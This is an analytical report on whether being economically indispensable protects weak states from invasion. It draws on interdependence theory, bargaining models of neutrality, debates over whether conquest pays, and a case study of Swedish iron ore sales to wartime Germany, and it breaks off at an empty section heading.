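# Economic indispensability as protection for small states

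## What does it mean to be protected by being useful?

One way a weak state might stay safe beside stronger ones is by being economically indispensable. The argument is that a great power will hesitate to attack a country that supplies something it needs, because the attack would put the supply at risk. Politicians, historians and strategists have applied this argument to countries that sold iron ore, oil, banking services, port facilities and, most prominently today, computer chips. It draws on a broader belief, which a commentary published by CNA (2026), a Singapore news outlet, describes as the reassuring thought that economic interdependence makes war costly. The claim about indispensability is narrower because it concerns one supplier and one need, and it could hold even where the two countries trade little else and distrust each other.

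The idea gained force in the early 1970s, when oil exporters with small armies disrupted the industrial economies. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye recall in *Power and Interdependence* (2012, first published in 1977) that even Hans Morgenthau, the leading theorist of military power, thought it unprecedented that militarily weak countries had near-monopolies over materials that advanced economies could not do without.

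Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party has since made the idea part of its programme. Its proposals on economic security set two aims, "strategic autonomy", meaning that Japan should not rely too heavily on other countries, and "strategic indispensability" (Suzuki 2021, *What Japan needs to do to boost its economic security*). Akira Amari, then the party's secretary general, bluntly defined the second as "securing the chokepoints of others" (The Japan Times 2021). According to the Stimson Center's *Defining Economic Security*, the reasoning is that one-of-a-kind technologies make Japan less vulnerable to pressure from abroad. The Institute of Geoeconomics' *Takaichi’s Twin Challenges* reports that the two aims still frame the Japanese debate. Pressure in these texts mostly means economic coercion, such as a cut in supplies. It is fairly easy to believe that a need for Japanese machinery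 might discourage an embargo. The claim that it would stop an army is much larger, and it is the one that matters to a state whose neighbour could overrun it.

Most studies in political science and economics call a state small if it has fewer than 10 or 15 million people, though some put the line as low as one million, Thorhallsson (2018) notes in *Studying small states*. A population limit does not suit this report because it would exclude Taiwan, which has about 23 million people but faces a neighbour some sixty times as populous. Thorhallsson also reviews a relational definition, in which a small state is the weaker party in an unequal relationship that it cannot change. Denmark is small relative to Germany but large relative to Iceland. Under the same approach, a great power is a state whose policy can change the regional or world setting. A German exit from the European Union would transform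 the Union, while a Danish exit would mainly affect Denmark. Efremova cites the political scientist Brantly Womack's view that the smaller side is far more exposed, but the larger side still cannot dictate the terms alone.

A weak state is indispensable to a stronger power when it supplies something the power needs and cannot replace soon enough at a bearable cost. Replacement, or substitution, can mean another source, another material or production at home. Indispensability therefore depends on which two countries are involved and when. The same mine may be vital to one power and of no interest to another. Often the supply depends on a chokepoint, which is a place, firm or process that a necessary flow must pass through and that has no ready replacement. The political scientist Mira Rapp-Hooper stressed at a Brookings (2026) event on Japan's economic security that a chokepoint is a bottleneck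 with an asymmetric effect, so closing it hurts one side more than the other.

### Three routes from usefulness to safety

Usefulness might protect a weak state by three quite different routes, and arguments about particular countries tend to run them together.

An attacker may lose the flow by attacking, as shelling wrecks the port, engineers leave, and foreign customers and lenders withdraw. The defenders may also make a demolition threat, warning that they will destroy what the invader wants before he can take it. This route works only where capture would end the flow. British Hong Kong is an example, though it was a colony rather than a state. China claimed the territory and had far more soldiers nearby. In December 1971 *Newsweek* reported that a Chinese official had told a Hong Kong businessman that no move would come for a long time. The magazine added that the colony, China's main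 source of foreign exchange, was "apparently" too important economically. British officials kept the item in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *International future of Hong Kong* (1971). On this reading, China stood to lose the income by taking the city, because it came from foreigners who traded there under British rule.

A third power may instead defend the supplier because it needs the product itself, even if the attacker has no use for it. In January 1980, weeks after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, President Jimmy Carter declared that the United States would use force if necessary against any outside power that tried to take control of the Persian Gulf, citing the region's oil. The small Gulf monarchies gained a defender by selling oil that the United States and its allies used. Such protection depends on whether the defender is able and willing to send forces that far, and it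 does not protect the supplier from the defender.

Finally, a weak state may protect itself through concessions, which are benefits such as cheap goods, credit or transit that it gives a stronger power in return for being left alone. The merchant republic of Ragusa, today's Dubrovnik, paid the Ottoman sultans a yearly tribute from the fifteenth century onward and went on governing itself for more than three hundred years. This arrangement depended on the sultans preferring a steady payment to whatever they could have extracted by conquest. It did not require Ragusa to be irreplaceable, since money from another source would have been just as useful to them. A state that relies on concessions also runs the risk that the stronger power will demand more later.

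These routes to protection can conflict. A small state that placates one great power with cheap credit may give that power's enemy a reason to blockade it, and a state that has promised its output to a protector has less to offer the neighbour it fears.

### Why trade volume is a poor measure of need

How much a country trades indicates little about how much others need it, though people who argue that a country is too useful to attack often cite the figure. Keohane and Nye compare a country that imports all its oil with one that imports furs, jewellery and perfume of the same value. The trade statistics would look alike, but only the first country would be in trouble if the imports stopped. Keohane and Nye therefore reserve the word "interdependence" for exchanges that would be costly to interrupt, and call the rest "interconnectedness".

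Keohane and Nye distinguish between a country's sensitivity and its vulnerability to a costly interruption. Sensitivity is how fast and how badly an outside change hurts a country while its policies stay the same. Vulnerability is the cost that remains after the country has changed its policies to cope. Suppose two countries each import 35 percent of their oil, and a price rise hits them equally at first. If one can shift to domestic sources at moderate cost and the other cannot, they are equally sensitive, but the second is far more vulnerable. The country hit worst at first may even turn out to be the least vulnerable. Import shares do not measure these differences. When Keohane and Nye wrote, the United States imported about 85 percent of its bauxite, the ore of aluminium. They point out that this did not show it to be vulnerable to bauxite exporters until one knew what a substitute would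 cost "in time as well as money".

In their account of the grain trade between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1972–75, the United States, as the supplier, was in the stronger position. Soviet purchases drove American grain prices up sharply, so the United States was sensitive to the trade. But the Americans could store their grain, accept lower prices at home or send more of it abroad as aid, while the basic Soviet alternative was to slaughter livestock and eat less meat. Washington could use the trade as a bargaining tool, as long as domestic groups with a stake in exports did not take control of the policy.

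Vulnerability is a better guide than sensitivity for a state that hopes its customers' need will protect it. But a government that expects a short war considers what its economy can withstand for some months, and over that period most dependence looks like sensitivity. The definition of indispensability covers both situations with the phrase "within the time that matters to it."

The economist Albert Hirschman had worked out the politics of unequal trade a generation earlier, in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), with Nazi Germany's dealings with its smaller neighbours much in mind. He distinguished two ways that trade makes a country more powerful. The supply effect is the strength it gains by importing goods, above all those useful in war, that it could not produce as cheaply or at all. The influence effect is the power it gains over a partner by being able to stop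 trading with it. This power is greater the more the partner gains from the trade, the longer and more painful its adjustment to losing it would be, and the stronger the domestic interests that depend on it. A large country can gain such power easily by trading with small ones, because the same amount of trade matters more to them. Hirschman built one index to measure whether the big trading nations had favoured smaller partners, and another to measure how heavily countries relied on one or a few markets.

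Hirschman's analysis implies that trade with a great power usually endangers a weak state's independence. The weak state can hope for protection only if the influence effect is reversed, so that the great power is the one that cannot do without the trade. Great powers have good reason to prevent that. The economist Barry Eichengreen, in a column carried by interest.co.nz, sees the supply effect today in the stockpiling of rare earths, efforts to become self-sufficient in semiconductors, and "friendshoring", the shifting of trade and investment to friendly countries. Each measure makes the buyer safer and reduces what it would lose by attacking the original supplier.

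In a hypothetical example, a weak state with an economy of $50 billion a year sells $20 billion of goods to a great power with a $10 trillion economy. The trade equals 40 percent of the weak state's economy and 0.2 percent of the great power's.

Suppose the goods are clothing. If the trade stops, the great power buys from other countries at prices 5 percent higher and pays an extra $1 billion a year, or 0.01 percent of its economy. The weak state finds other buyers for only half its output and loses sales worth a fifth of its economy. The weak state therefore depends on the great power, which hardly depends on it at all.

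Now suppose that the shares of trade are the same, but the $20 billion buys a component that nobody else makes, and factories contributing $500 billion a year to the great power's economy cannot run without it. If the supply stops, the great power loses 5 percent of its economy in each of the three years it takes to build a replacement plant. The plant then supplies the component for $30 billion a year, so the great power pays an extra $10 billion a year, or 0.1 percent of its economy. It is very sensitive to losing the supply but, over a decade, not very vulnerable.

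| If the trade stops | Great power's loss in the first year | Great power's yearly loss after three years | Weak state's loss in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 0.01% of its economy | 0.01% | 20% |
| Unique component | 5% | 0.1% | 20% |

In both cases, the weak state suffers more relative to the size of its economy. This would matter a great deal in a trade dispute, because each side asks which of them can hold out longer. But a great power considering an invasion weighs its own loss against what it hopes to gain, and the victim's suffering does not affect that calculation. So a weak state can be the more dependent partner and still have some protection, provided that the attacker's loss would be large enough. The protection also depends on who inside the great power bears that loss, because national gains from trade restrain a government only so far as the people who decide,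 or those they answer to, feel them. The commentary published by CNA observes that trade with China brought the United States enormous total benefits but displaced workers in particular places, whose anger then fed protectionism.

A power that cannot do without a supply has a reason to spare the supplier, but also a reason to stop depending on anyone's goodwill. Keohane and Nye rank military force above economic vulnerability as a source of power, and vulnerability above sensitivity; higher-ranked tools are more burdensome to use, but states turn to them as the stakes rise. When the United States exploited Japan's dependence on imports through an embargo in 1940–41, Japan responded by attacking Pearl Harbor and the Philippines.

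### What would count as evidence

Hong Kong stayed British for decades beside a government that claimed it, but this does not prove that its usefulness protected it. Nye (2023), writing about deterrence in general, compares such reasoning to that of a man who puts a "No Elephants" sign on his front door and credits the sign when no elephants come in. Wikipedia's *Deterrence theory* describes deterrence as a case where an actor who would otherwise have acted refrains because of the expected consequences. To show that indispensability protected a weak state, one would therefore have to find a power that could have attacked, considered it, and held back because it would have lost what the state supplied.

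Hong Kong meets part of this standard. The CIA's *Factors Affecting the Status of Hong Kong (to September 1950)* (1949) mentions a growing belief that the colony was militarily untenable in the long run, so China probably could have taken it. It is much less clear whether Chinese leaders considered doing so. Earlier historians held that the Communist Party put off recovering the territory in 1949 for fear of drawing in the United States, but *建国前後の中国共産党の香港政策* (2013), a study in the *Keio SFC Journal*, concludes that the party had no plan to take it back. If that is right, the foreign exchange Hong Kong provided did not prevent an attack, because none was planned.

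The motive is no easier to establish. In June 1949 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, let the British know that Washington would back them if the Communists launched a full-scale attack, according to the Foreign Office's *Telegram No. 113* (1949). A private assurance could restrain Beijing only if Beijing suspected it, but the risk of American involvement would have been a reason for caution regardless of what Hong Kong earned. The CIA expected China to retaliate if Britain refused to make the colony's economic facilities available, which makes Hong Kong's safety look more like the result of a British concession. The reassuring message that *Newsweek* reported in 1971 covered Taiwan as well as Hong Kong. Taiwan was not earning foreign exchange for the mainland, so the magazine's economic explanation cannot account for the whole promise.

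Canada fails a different part of the test. It sells oil and gas to a neighbour that could defeat it, and Keohane and Nye describe it bargaining over those exports without fear of military retaliation. But they also say that neither government seriously considered using force against the other. We therefore can't infer from Canada's safety in the decades they studied how much its oil and gas would have protected it from an American government that did consider force.

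Better evidence would come from inside the stronger power, such as minutes of a meeting where officials weighed an invasion against the lost imports, or an order withdrawn after a minister had estimated the damage. The timing of threats can also help. If they grow as the power builds up stocks or finds another supplier, and nothing else important has changed, its need for the imports had probably helped restrain it. Public statements are weaker evidence, because leaders who hold back for fear of defeat may prefer to give an economic reason, and suppliers like to believe in their own importance.

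Scholars of deterrence have long struggled with this. *Deterrence* (Lebow and Stein 2011, first published in 1990) examined two prominent statistical studies and found that neither dealt adequately with the difficulty of building a valid set of cases. *Dancing in the Dark* (2023), a report from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, lists "the problem of the dog that didn't bark" among seven common errors in judging deterrence. An attack that never comes leaves few documents to explain why, while an attack on an indispensable supplier leaves many and shows at least that being needed was not enough to protect it on that occasion. Being needed may still have delayed that attack or prevented an earlier one that nobody recorded.

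## When does trading with a weak state pay better than conquering it?

A great power that needs what a weak state supplies can buy it or seize it. Greater need does not by itself favour either choice, because it makes both trade and conquest more valuable. The weak state's safety depends on whether the power gains more by trading with it and leaving it independent than it would gain from conquest after subtracting the costs of invasion, occupation and lost output.

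The economic historian Eric Golson put this comparison into a small bargaining model in 2011, to explain how Spain, Sweden and Switzerland stayed out of the Second World War. He calls the stronger power the belligerent and the weak state the neutral. X is the belligerent's net gain from attacking, which is negative if the war would cost more than it brought in. Z is the neutral's concession, in goods, credit, labour or political favours. Y is the neutral's loss in an invasion. The belligerent prefers peace if the concession exceeds what it would gain by war, and the neutral prefers to concede if that costs less than an invasion would. Peace therefore holds when

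X < Z < Y.

A sensible neutral gives only slightly more than X. If X is well below zero, the neutral doesn't have to give anything and may even overcharge the belligerent for essential goods, which makes Z negative. If X is larger than Y, no concession suits both sides and bargaining cannot prevent the war. These values hold for only one round. X falls when the belligerent's troops are busy elsewhere and rises when they become available again, at which point the neutral has to offer more.

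Golson treats Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands and Norway as cases where X was too large for any concession to match. The Netherlands had ports, gold reserves and factories but no tanks, while Germany had some 4,700. Belgium lay on the route around the Maginot Line, the French border fortifications. He argues that Germany would have lost more and gained less by invading the three countries that survived. This is plausible, but he is judging X after the event. If we call X large wherever Germany invaded and small wherever it did not, the model only describes what happened.

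Golson also uses Z for two different amounts. He defines it as the cost of the concession to the neutral, but compares it with X as though it were the belligerent's gain. The two amounts are equal for a cash payment or a price discount, but often differ for other concessions. Letting trains cross its territory may cost a neutral very little and save the belligerent a long detour by sea. A more careful version would have separate terms for the stronger power's gain, which must exceed X, and the weak state's cost, which must stay below Y. The correction matters for indispensable suppliers because their goods may be worth far more to the buyer than they cost to make. Such a state can make peace worth more than conquest and still earn a profit.

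### Trading with two enemies

A neutral caught between two warring powers has to keep the peace with both. For this case Golson adds a term A, the value of the neutral's trade to the belligerent's enemy. A belligerent that invades also puts an end to that trade, so the concession now has to exceed X + A, and the condition for peace becomes

X + A < Z < Y.

The condition must hold for each belligerent separately. Golson also uses A for the most that one belligerent will let the neutral give the other, which is a further condition. A neutral might offer one belligerent enough to make invasion unattractive and still provoke an attack by what it sells to the other.

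If each belligerent counts whatever the enemy receives as an equal loss to itself, the model implies that a neutral can satisfy both only when their net gains from invading add up to less than zero. The first belligerent requires Z₁ > X₁ + Z₂ and the second requires Z₂ > X₂ + Z₁, where Z is the concession each receives and X is its net gain from invading. Adding the two conditions cancels the concessions and leaves X₁ + X₂ < 0. However large its concessions, the neutral therefore also needs mountains, an army or some other obstacle that reduces the gains from invading. The condition is looser if the two sides want different things and neither cares much what the other gets.

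The arrangement can also collapse suddenly. Once one power seems likely to invade, its enemy has a reason to invade first, and the neutral's concessions to that enemy no longer deter it. Golson likens this to a bank run and cites Germany's invasion of Norway in 1940, which he attributes to fear of a British landing.

### A worked example

Suppose a weak state's supply is worth 100 a year to a great power, which buys it for 60. Trade then yields 40 a year. If the power conquers the supplier, it stops paying, but the war halves output and the occupation costs 20 a year. Conquest yields 50 − 20 = 30 a year, so trade is better even if the invasion costs nothing.

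If 90 percent of output survives instead, conquest yields 90 − 20 = 70 a year, or 30 more than trade. An invasion that costs 150 pays for itself in five years. Before counting the cost of invasion, conquest and trade yield the same amount when 60 percent of output survives.

Now suppose a rival also buys from the weak state, and denying the rival that supply is worth 25 a year to the great power. This amount corresponds to Golson's A.

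| Case | Yearly yield | Compared with trade | Years to repay an invasion costing 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | 40 | – | – |
| Conquest, half of output survives | 30 | −10 | never |
| Conquest, 90% survives | 70 | +30 | 5 |
| Conquest, half survives, rival loses supply | 55 | +15 | 10 |
| Conquest, 90% survives, rival loses supply | 95 | +55 | just under 3 |

Denying a rival the mine's output makes conquest worthwhile even when half that output is lost, because the rival gets none of it, however little the conqueror salvages. If denial were worth 70 a year, the power would gain more by seizing a completely ruined mine than by trading for the output of a working one, before counting the cost of the invasion. It might instead bomb the mine and avoid an occupation.

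The weak state can respond by cutting its price. In the case where 90 percent of output survives and there is no rival, if the great power expects to hold the territory for ten years, the invasion costs 15 a year over that period and conquest yields 55. If the weak state lowers its price from 60 to 44, trade yields 56 and is again slightly better. The concession costs the weak state 16 a year, which it will probably accept if the alternative is occupation.

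### Resistance, time and the demolition threat

An army protects the weak state mainly by raising the cost of invasion. If that cost doubles to 300, the conquest takes ten years to repay it instead of five. Fighting may also wreck the mines and railways, which reduces what the invader captures even if the defender never planned to destroy anything.

The time horizon matters because an attacker pays for the invasion at once but collects the output over years. If its government looks three years ahead, an invasion that costs 150 averages 50 a year, which reduces the annual yield of conquest from 70 to 20. Trade then yields twice as much. But a short horizon does not protect a country with something to loot. If the invader can seize gold worth 100 in the first week, the net cost of the invasion drops to 50, or about 17 a year over three years, and conquest yields about 53 a year, more than trade.

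A threat to demolish the plant lowers the share of output that an invader can expect to survive. In the example, suppose the defenders can cut that share from 90 percent to 10 by blowing up the plant. If the invader puts their chance of success at q, it expects a yield of 70 − 80q a year, which is less than the 40 from trade once q exceeds 37.5 percent. If the invader also counts the cost of the invasion, spread over ten years, a chance of 19 percent is enough. So the threat can deter an invader even if it thinks the defenders will probably fail.

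Making the threat credible is harder than it appears from these numbers. Before an invasion, the threat does little harm and may prevent the war. Once troops have crossed the border, it has failed, and carrying it out would ruin the people it was meant to protect, who will still need wages under occupation and may face reprisals. An invader may reasonably expect the government to back down, or owners and workers to disable the charges. The defender can reduce this doubt by laying the charges in peacetime and giving local officers standing orders to detonate them, so that nobody has to decide during a defeat. But charges that are easy to set off can also go off by accident, and customers who learn of them may look for another supplier.

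How well a threat to demolish an asset deters an invader depends as much on how long repairs would take as on how much would be destroyed. An invader with long-term aims will hardly care about losing a bridge that engineers can rebuild in three months, though one that needs the supply this winter might. The threat also gives the attacker a reason to strike by surprise and take the plant intact. It is much weaker against an attacker who mainly wants to deny the supply to a rival, since demolition would achieve that too.

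### How much output survives an occupation?

The example depends heavily on whether a conqueror gets half the output or nearly all of it, and scholars disagree about this. In *Does Conquest Pay?*, the political scientist Peter Liberman (1996) concluded that ruthless invaders can make industrial societies work for them by repressing opposition and compelling collaboration. He examined the German occupations of both world wars, the Franco-Belgian occupation of the Ruhr and Rhineland in the 1920s, the Japanese empire and Soviet rule in Eastern Europe. A modern economy makes this easier in some ways, because people who no longer grow their own food must work or starve. Liberman rejects what he calls the quagmire view, held by many, that nationalism had made advanced countries unprofitable to conquer because the people would strike, hide goods and sabotage machinery until the occupation cost more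 than it brought in.

France under German occupation is the most striking evidence for his view. The French handed over 479 billion francs between 1940 and 1944, according to Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor*, and the payments were equivalent to 55.5 percent of French output in 1943. The economic model in *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* implies that the payments required a 16 percent cut in consumption for twenty years. Fewer than 40,000 German occupation officers, many over-age or unfit, administered the whole country, so in terms of the example, Germany's yearly cost of holding France was tiny. White, in *The Long Shadow of Vichy*, attributes the steady payments to the collaboration of the French elite and the passivity of most of the population.

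An occupier can take a large share of a shrunken economy, so these payments do not show that output survived. *The contribution of Occupied Europe to the German wartime economy* (2019), a research blog post, reviews estimates for the occupied countries together and puts their contribution at 10 to 15 percent of German national product in any one war year, or 20 percent on another reckoning. The countries Germany had overrun by the end of 1940 had a potential output about equal to its own. Germany devoted about 60 percent of its own product to the war, so even on the higher estimate the occupied economies contributed about a third as much as a German economy of the same size would have. This is less than Liberman's estimate that a sullen vassal is worth about half as much as a committed ally, though the figures are rough and leave out forced labour.

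The blog post also attributes the shortfall to the occupied countries' simultaneous loss of colonies, overseas trade and foreign credit, and to disrupted coal mining, which crippled French transport. It adds that Germany tried to have French and Dutch companies supply its army in 1941 and 1942, but the attempts failed once local stocks ran out because subcontractors did not deliver parts. Germany found it easier to move the machines and workers to its own territory. *Did the German Occupation (1940–1945) Ruin Dutch Industry?* (Klemann, 2008) uses new production statistics to re-examine the older Dutch literature's account of exploitation that ended in impoverishment and hunger. An occupier can evidently collect a great deal of money and still fail to get the one complicated product it came for, and for an indispensable supplier this failure matters more than the total extracted.

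In *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (1999), the political scientist Stephen Brooks disputes Liberman's reading on other grounds. He points out that Liberman studied only places that an invader had managed to conquer and exploit. Countries with weak resistance are easier both to conquer and to exploit, so the sample probably exaggerates how well conquest pays. The Nazis extracted a great deal from France, but they might have had much more trouble in Britain.

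Brooks also doubts that Soviet rule in Eastern Europe, Liberman's only case from after 1945, paid at all. One estimate he cites put the cost of the Soviet empire at up to 3 percent of Soviet national product in 1980, nearly two thirds of it spent in Eastern Europe. Liberman had counted the satellite states' military spending as offsetting the subsidies they received. That spending supports his case only if their armies would have fought for Moscow, which is doubtful for Czechoslovakia and Hungary after the Soviet invasions.

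Brooks argues mainly that advanced economies have changed since the occupations Liberman studied. A conqueror can take over a mine or carry away a harvest, but it gains less from a firm whose value lies in what its employees know, because some of them will flee and the machines may be of little use without them. A supervisor can see whether a miner is working but can't easily tell whether an engineer is, so the conqueror may need close surveillance, which tends to reduce innovation. Investors will also hesitate to finance risky projects under a ruler who could confiscate the proceeds. And production chains now often cross many borders, so a conqueror may capture one link and have to buy the rest. Brooks's *Producing Security* expands this argument into a general theory of how the globalization of production affects war.

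Brooks accepts that Liberman has refuted the quagmire view as a general rule. He offers his own arguments as deductions, none decisive alone, and had no case of an occupied knowledge economy to test them on. For ore, oil or grain, Liberman's evidence is the better guide, and a supplier of these goods should assume that a ruthless conqueror could restore much of the output. A supplier of specialised manufactures can reasonably hope that a conqueror would get much less, as the failed orders to French and Dutch firms also suggest.

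Liberman's claim is also narrower than his title suggests. He leaves out the cost of the fighting, sanctions by other countries and the strategic value of the territory. In the example, he asks whether conquest yields 30 a year or 70, not whether the invasion costing 150 is worthwhile. Alex Danchev's unfriendly review, *Vassals can be good for you* (Times Higher Education, 1996), quotes Liberman's admission that the reactions of other powers make most expansion "dangerous and unprofitable". Exploiting France did not save Germany from the coalition that its conquests brought together.

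A richer conqueror may also have better uses for its people. *Crude Calculations* (2021) examines why powerful countries no longer conquer states whose wealth would be easy to extract, focusing on the conqueror's own productivity. Higher productivity has opposing effects on the profit from conquest, one of which is to raise the opportunity cost. A soldier guarding an oil field abroad could be working at home, and the more he would produce at home, the more the occupation costs.

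### The fear of being cut off

The example so far assumes that trade yields 40 a year with certainty, but a real buyer has to consider whether the supply will continue. If the buyer sees only a 75 percent chance of supply in any year, trade is worth 30 a year, the same as conquest with half the output lost. If the invasion also costs the equivalent of 15 a year, the chance would have to fall below 37.5 percent for conquest to pay better.

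The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that a state's dependence on trade can encourage either peace or war, depending on whether the state expects the trade to continue. If it does, heavy dependence gives it a strong reason for peace. If it expects to lose the trade, the same dependence gives it a reason to attack while it still can, because otherwise it would have to rebuild an economy that had come to rely on imports. Copeland published the theory in 1996 and expanded it in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). It allows that either side of an older debate can be right: liberals had long argued that trade prevents war, while realists replied that dependence makes states insecure and tempts them to seize what they need.

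Copeland applied the theory to Germany before both world wars and to Japan's decision for war in 1941, after the American embargo. The theory fits these cases imperfectly. Germany had rearmed and Japan had invaded China before their access to foreign supplies became much less certain, and their own aggression had helped cut off that access. A leader who already intends to conquer can also cite the danger of blockade as a justification.

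Even so, Copeland's argument implies that being indispensable can also make a weak state a target. The more a great power needs the supply, the more it has to fear from a change of government in the supplying country, an exclusive contract with a rival or a blockade by a third power. A weak state that keeps reminding its customer of its dependence may therefore encourage the customer to seize the source. To ease these fears, the supplier can offer long contracts, stay out of alliances and let the customer build up stocks, though with stocks the customer needs the supplier less.

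### What the model leaves out

Golson's inequalities assume that both sides want material gain and can estimate it. Germany's attack on the Soviet Union in June 1941 fits neither assumption well. The Soviet Union was not a weak state, but it was selling Germany grain, oil and ores that the British blockade made hard to get elsewhere. In May 1941 Karl Schnurre, the German official who had negotiated the trade, reported that deliveries were going well and thought Moscow would probably grant even more than the current treaty promised. The trade was therefore valuable, and perhaps becoming more so. But Hitler wanted to destroy communism and take land for German settlement, which no Soviet concession could have given him. He also misjudged how hard conquest would be, expecting to win within months.

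Weak states may refuse a bargain too. In August 1914 Germany demanded passage through Belgium and offered to respect its independence and pay for any damage. In purely material terms, accepting might well have harmed Belgium less than the invasion and four-year occupation that followed. The Belgian government refused, saying that accepting would sacrifice the nation's honour. It also had obligations as a neutral and hoped for British help, so the refusal was not simply irrational, but a model that counts only goods and losses leaves out the reason the government gave.

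The model also does not include the effect of a concession on the next round. A weak state that keeps the peace by supplying weapons or fuel makes its customer better able to invade a year later.

Even leaders who care only about material gain have to guess how much output will survive a conquest. This is hard to know in advance, and the people best placed to estimate it often have a stake in the answer. A supplier will exaggerate how fragile its mines and factories are, while officers who want the war will insist that they can restore production quickly.

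## Did iron ore keep Germany out of Sweden?

Sweden sold iron ore to Germany for almost all of the Second World War and escaped invasion, although German troops occupied Denmark and Norway in April 1940 and fought from Finnish soil after June 1941. Golson (2019), in *The Economics of Neutrality in World War II*, counts Sweden among the neutrals that kept their independence through economic concessions. There is good evidence that German leaders needed the ore, at least for the first year of the war, but little evidence that fear of losing it kept them from invading.

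### What Germany bought

Before the war, Germany took about 75 percent of Sweden's iron ore exports and Britain about 12 percent (Dahlquist 2024, *Oil and Iron*). Most of the ore came from Lapland, in the far north, and was about 60 percent iron. Fritz, in *German-Swedish Economic Relations during World War II*, gives two reasons why German leaders worried so much about it. Rich ore needs less coke, labour and furnace capacity for each ton of iron, and Germany was short of all three. Using it saved 2 million tons of coal a year. Germany also depended on Sweden for certain low-phosphorus grades, which its armaments works needed for high-quality steel. Fritz quotes the German description of these grades as *nicht ersetzbar* (not replaceable).

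Fritz's figures, in millions of tons of contained iron, show how much of Germany's ore came from Sweden and how much Germany would have had without it.

| Year | Total supply | From Sweden | Swedish share | Supply without Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 15.1 | 6.2 | 41.2% | 8.9 |
| 1940 | 13.4 | 5.3 | 39.9% | 8.0 |
| 1941 | 18.7 | 5.0 | 26.9% | 13.7 |
| 1942 | 18.2 | 4.2 | 23.2% | 13.9 |
| 1943 | 20.3 | 5.6 | 27.5% | 14.7 |
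| 1944 | 11.0 | 2.6 | 23.9% | 8.4 |

The Swedish share fell after 1940 mainly because Germany had conquered other ore fields, especially those of Lorraine in eastern France. Even without Swedish ore, Germany would have had slightly more iron in 1941 than it had in 1940 with Swedish ore. Sweden came closest to being indispensable in the first winter of the war, before the fall of France gave Germany a substitute.

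Swedish ore was also cheap. In the mid-1930s the German steel industry's coordinating body estimated that a ton of pig iron cost about 46 Reichsmarks to make from Swedish ore, taxes included, and 97 from German ore. Sweden held its price until 1945. Golson reckons Germany may have saved 1.9 billion Reichsmarks over the war, equal to more than a quarter of Sweden's national income in 1938. That is an upper limit, because it compares Swedish ore only with German ore and leaves out the ore Germany could get from Lorraine after 1940.

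Germany did not show the same restraint over its own prices. In August 1941, Fritz's price index (1938 = 100) stood at 99 for Swedish ore and 216 for German coal and coke. Sweden mined very little coal and could no longer buy it from Britain. From the autumn of 1941 it also had to give Germany trade credits, because German deliveries had fallen behind after the attack on the Soviet Union.

Sweden sold Germany less ore than it could have. Britain stopped buying Swedish ore in 1940, which freed more than 2 million tons a year. By one estimate, Sweden could have raised its exports to Germany and German-controlled Europe by 73 percent, but by weight those exports never rose above their 1938 level. Golson interprets this as Swedish restraint, in line with a promise to Britain. But Donges (2024), in *Import Dependence and Strategic War Planning*, reports that German companies contracted for more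 Swedish ore in 1941 than in 1939 and lacked the ships to carry it. If shipping was the limit, a Swedish refusal to sell more would have hurt Germany little, so Germany's acceptance of it is weak evidence of Swedish bargaining power.

Sweden's other important product was ball bearings, which reduce friction between moving parts. Tanks, aircraft engines and submarines cannot run without them. Sweden's SKF had a near monopoly on high-quality bearings in Europe. SKF and its subsidiaries supplied about 58 percent of Germany's bearings and 31 percent of Britain's, according to *Did Swedish ball bearings keep the Second World War going?* (2012). Direct exports from Sweden made up only about 10 percent of German supplies and 15 percent of British ones.

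The rest came from local plants that SKF partly owned, the most important at Schweinfurt in Bavaria and Luton in England. The Schweinfurt works used Swedish capital, designs and machine tools, but SKF did not control its operations. Sweden could therefore have stopped its own shipments but not most of Germany's bearing supply, and Germany did not have to invade Sweden to get the factories. SKF lost much of the leverage its know-how might have brought by building plants in its customers' countries.

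### How much the ore mattered to the war

Historians have argued since the 1960s over whether Germany could have fought on without Swedish ore. In *Sweden's iron ore exports to Germany, 1933-1944*, Karlbom (1965) asked how much of German consumption the ore covered and whether the armaments programme could have continued without it. He judged the dependence to be very great. Alan Milward and Jörg-Johannes Jäger both disputed his answers in 1967. Milward believed that until the attack on the Soviet Union Germany ran a "Blitzkrieg economy", arming for short campaigns with the capacity it already had. On that view, losing the ore mattered little because it would take months to reduce tank production, and the government expected to win before then. Karlbom replied in 1968 that this was a gross simplification, because General Georg Thomas, who ran the armed forces' economic planning, had called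 for armament "in depth" long before the autumn of 1941.

Later research mostly contradicts Milward's picture of the German economy. Donges cites heavy investment in war industries and in substitutes for scarce metals as signs that Germany was preparing for a long war. But his findings on ore are close to Milward's conclusion.

Donges uses the spring of 1940 as a test. During the fighting in Norway, no ore left Narvik, the Norwegian port that served the Lapland mines, and ice closed the Swedish port of Luleå. Germany had already lost shipments from territories under British and French control. The Ruhr steelworks made up part of the loss with low-grade ore from Salzgitter in central Germany, where the state had founded a mining and steel company in 1937 for such an emergency. Before the fighting, the steelworks had bought far less of this ore than their contracts allowed because it took so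 much coke to smelt, but in the summer of 1940 they took more than the contracts provided for.

The test was short, however, and Dahlquist reports that German ore stocks fell from 4.2 million tons in 1939 to 1.8 million by April 1940. Nobody knows how the steelworks would have coped with a second such winter, because Germany controlled the French ore fields by then. Donges finds that after that, labour and coking coal, rather than ore, limited steel production.

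The rich Swedish ore saved Germany labour and coking coal. From mid-1940 onward, Germany could probably have done without most of it, but only by using coal and miners that it needed elsewhere. The low-phosphorus grades were the exception, and a few months without them might have hurt arms production more than the total tonnage would lead one to expect. Golson agrees with Milward that the ore was not crucial in the short term. He thinks the same of Swedish bearings, because withholding them would have slowed the German and British war efforts without ending either.

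Some Swedes played down the ore's importance at the time. Gerard De Geer, a mining engineer and member of parliament, complained that it was exaggerated in *The Importance of Sweden's Iron-Ore in the Present War* (De Geer 1939), which he wrote for readers at home and abroad. He promised to argue from metallurgy and statistics. A Swede also had a political reason to play down the ore, since a foreign government that thought it decisive might try to seize or destroy it.

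### How the ore drew armies north

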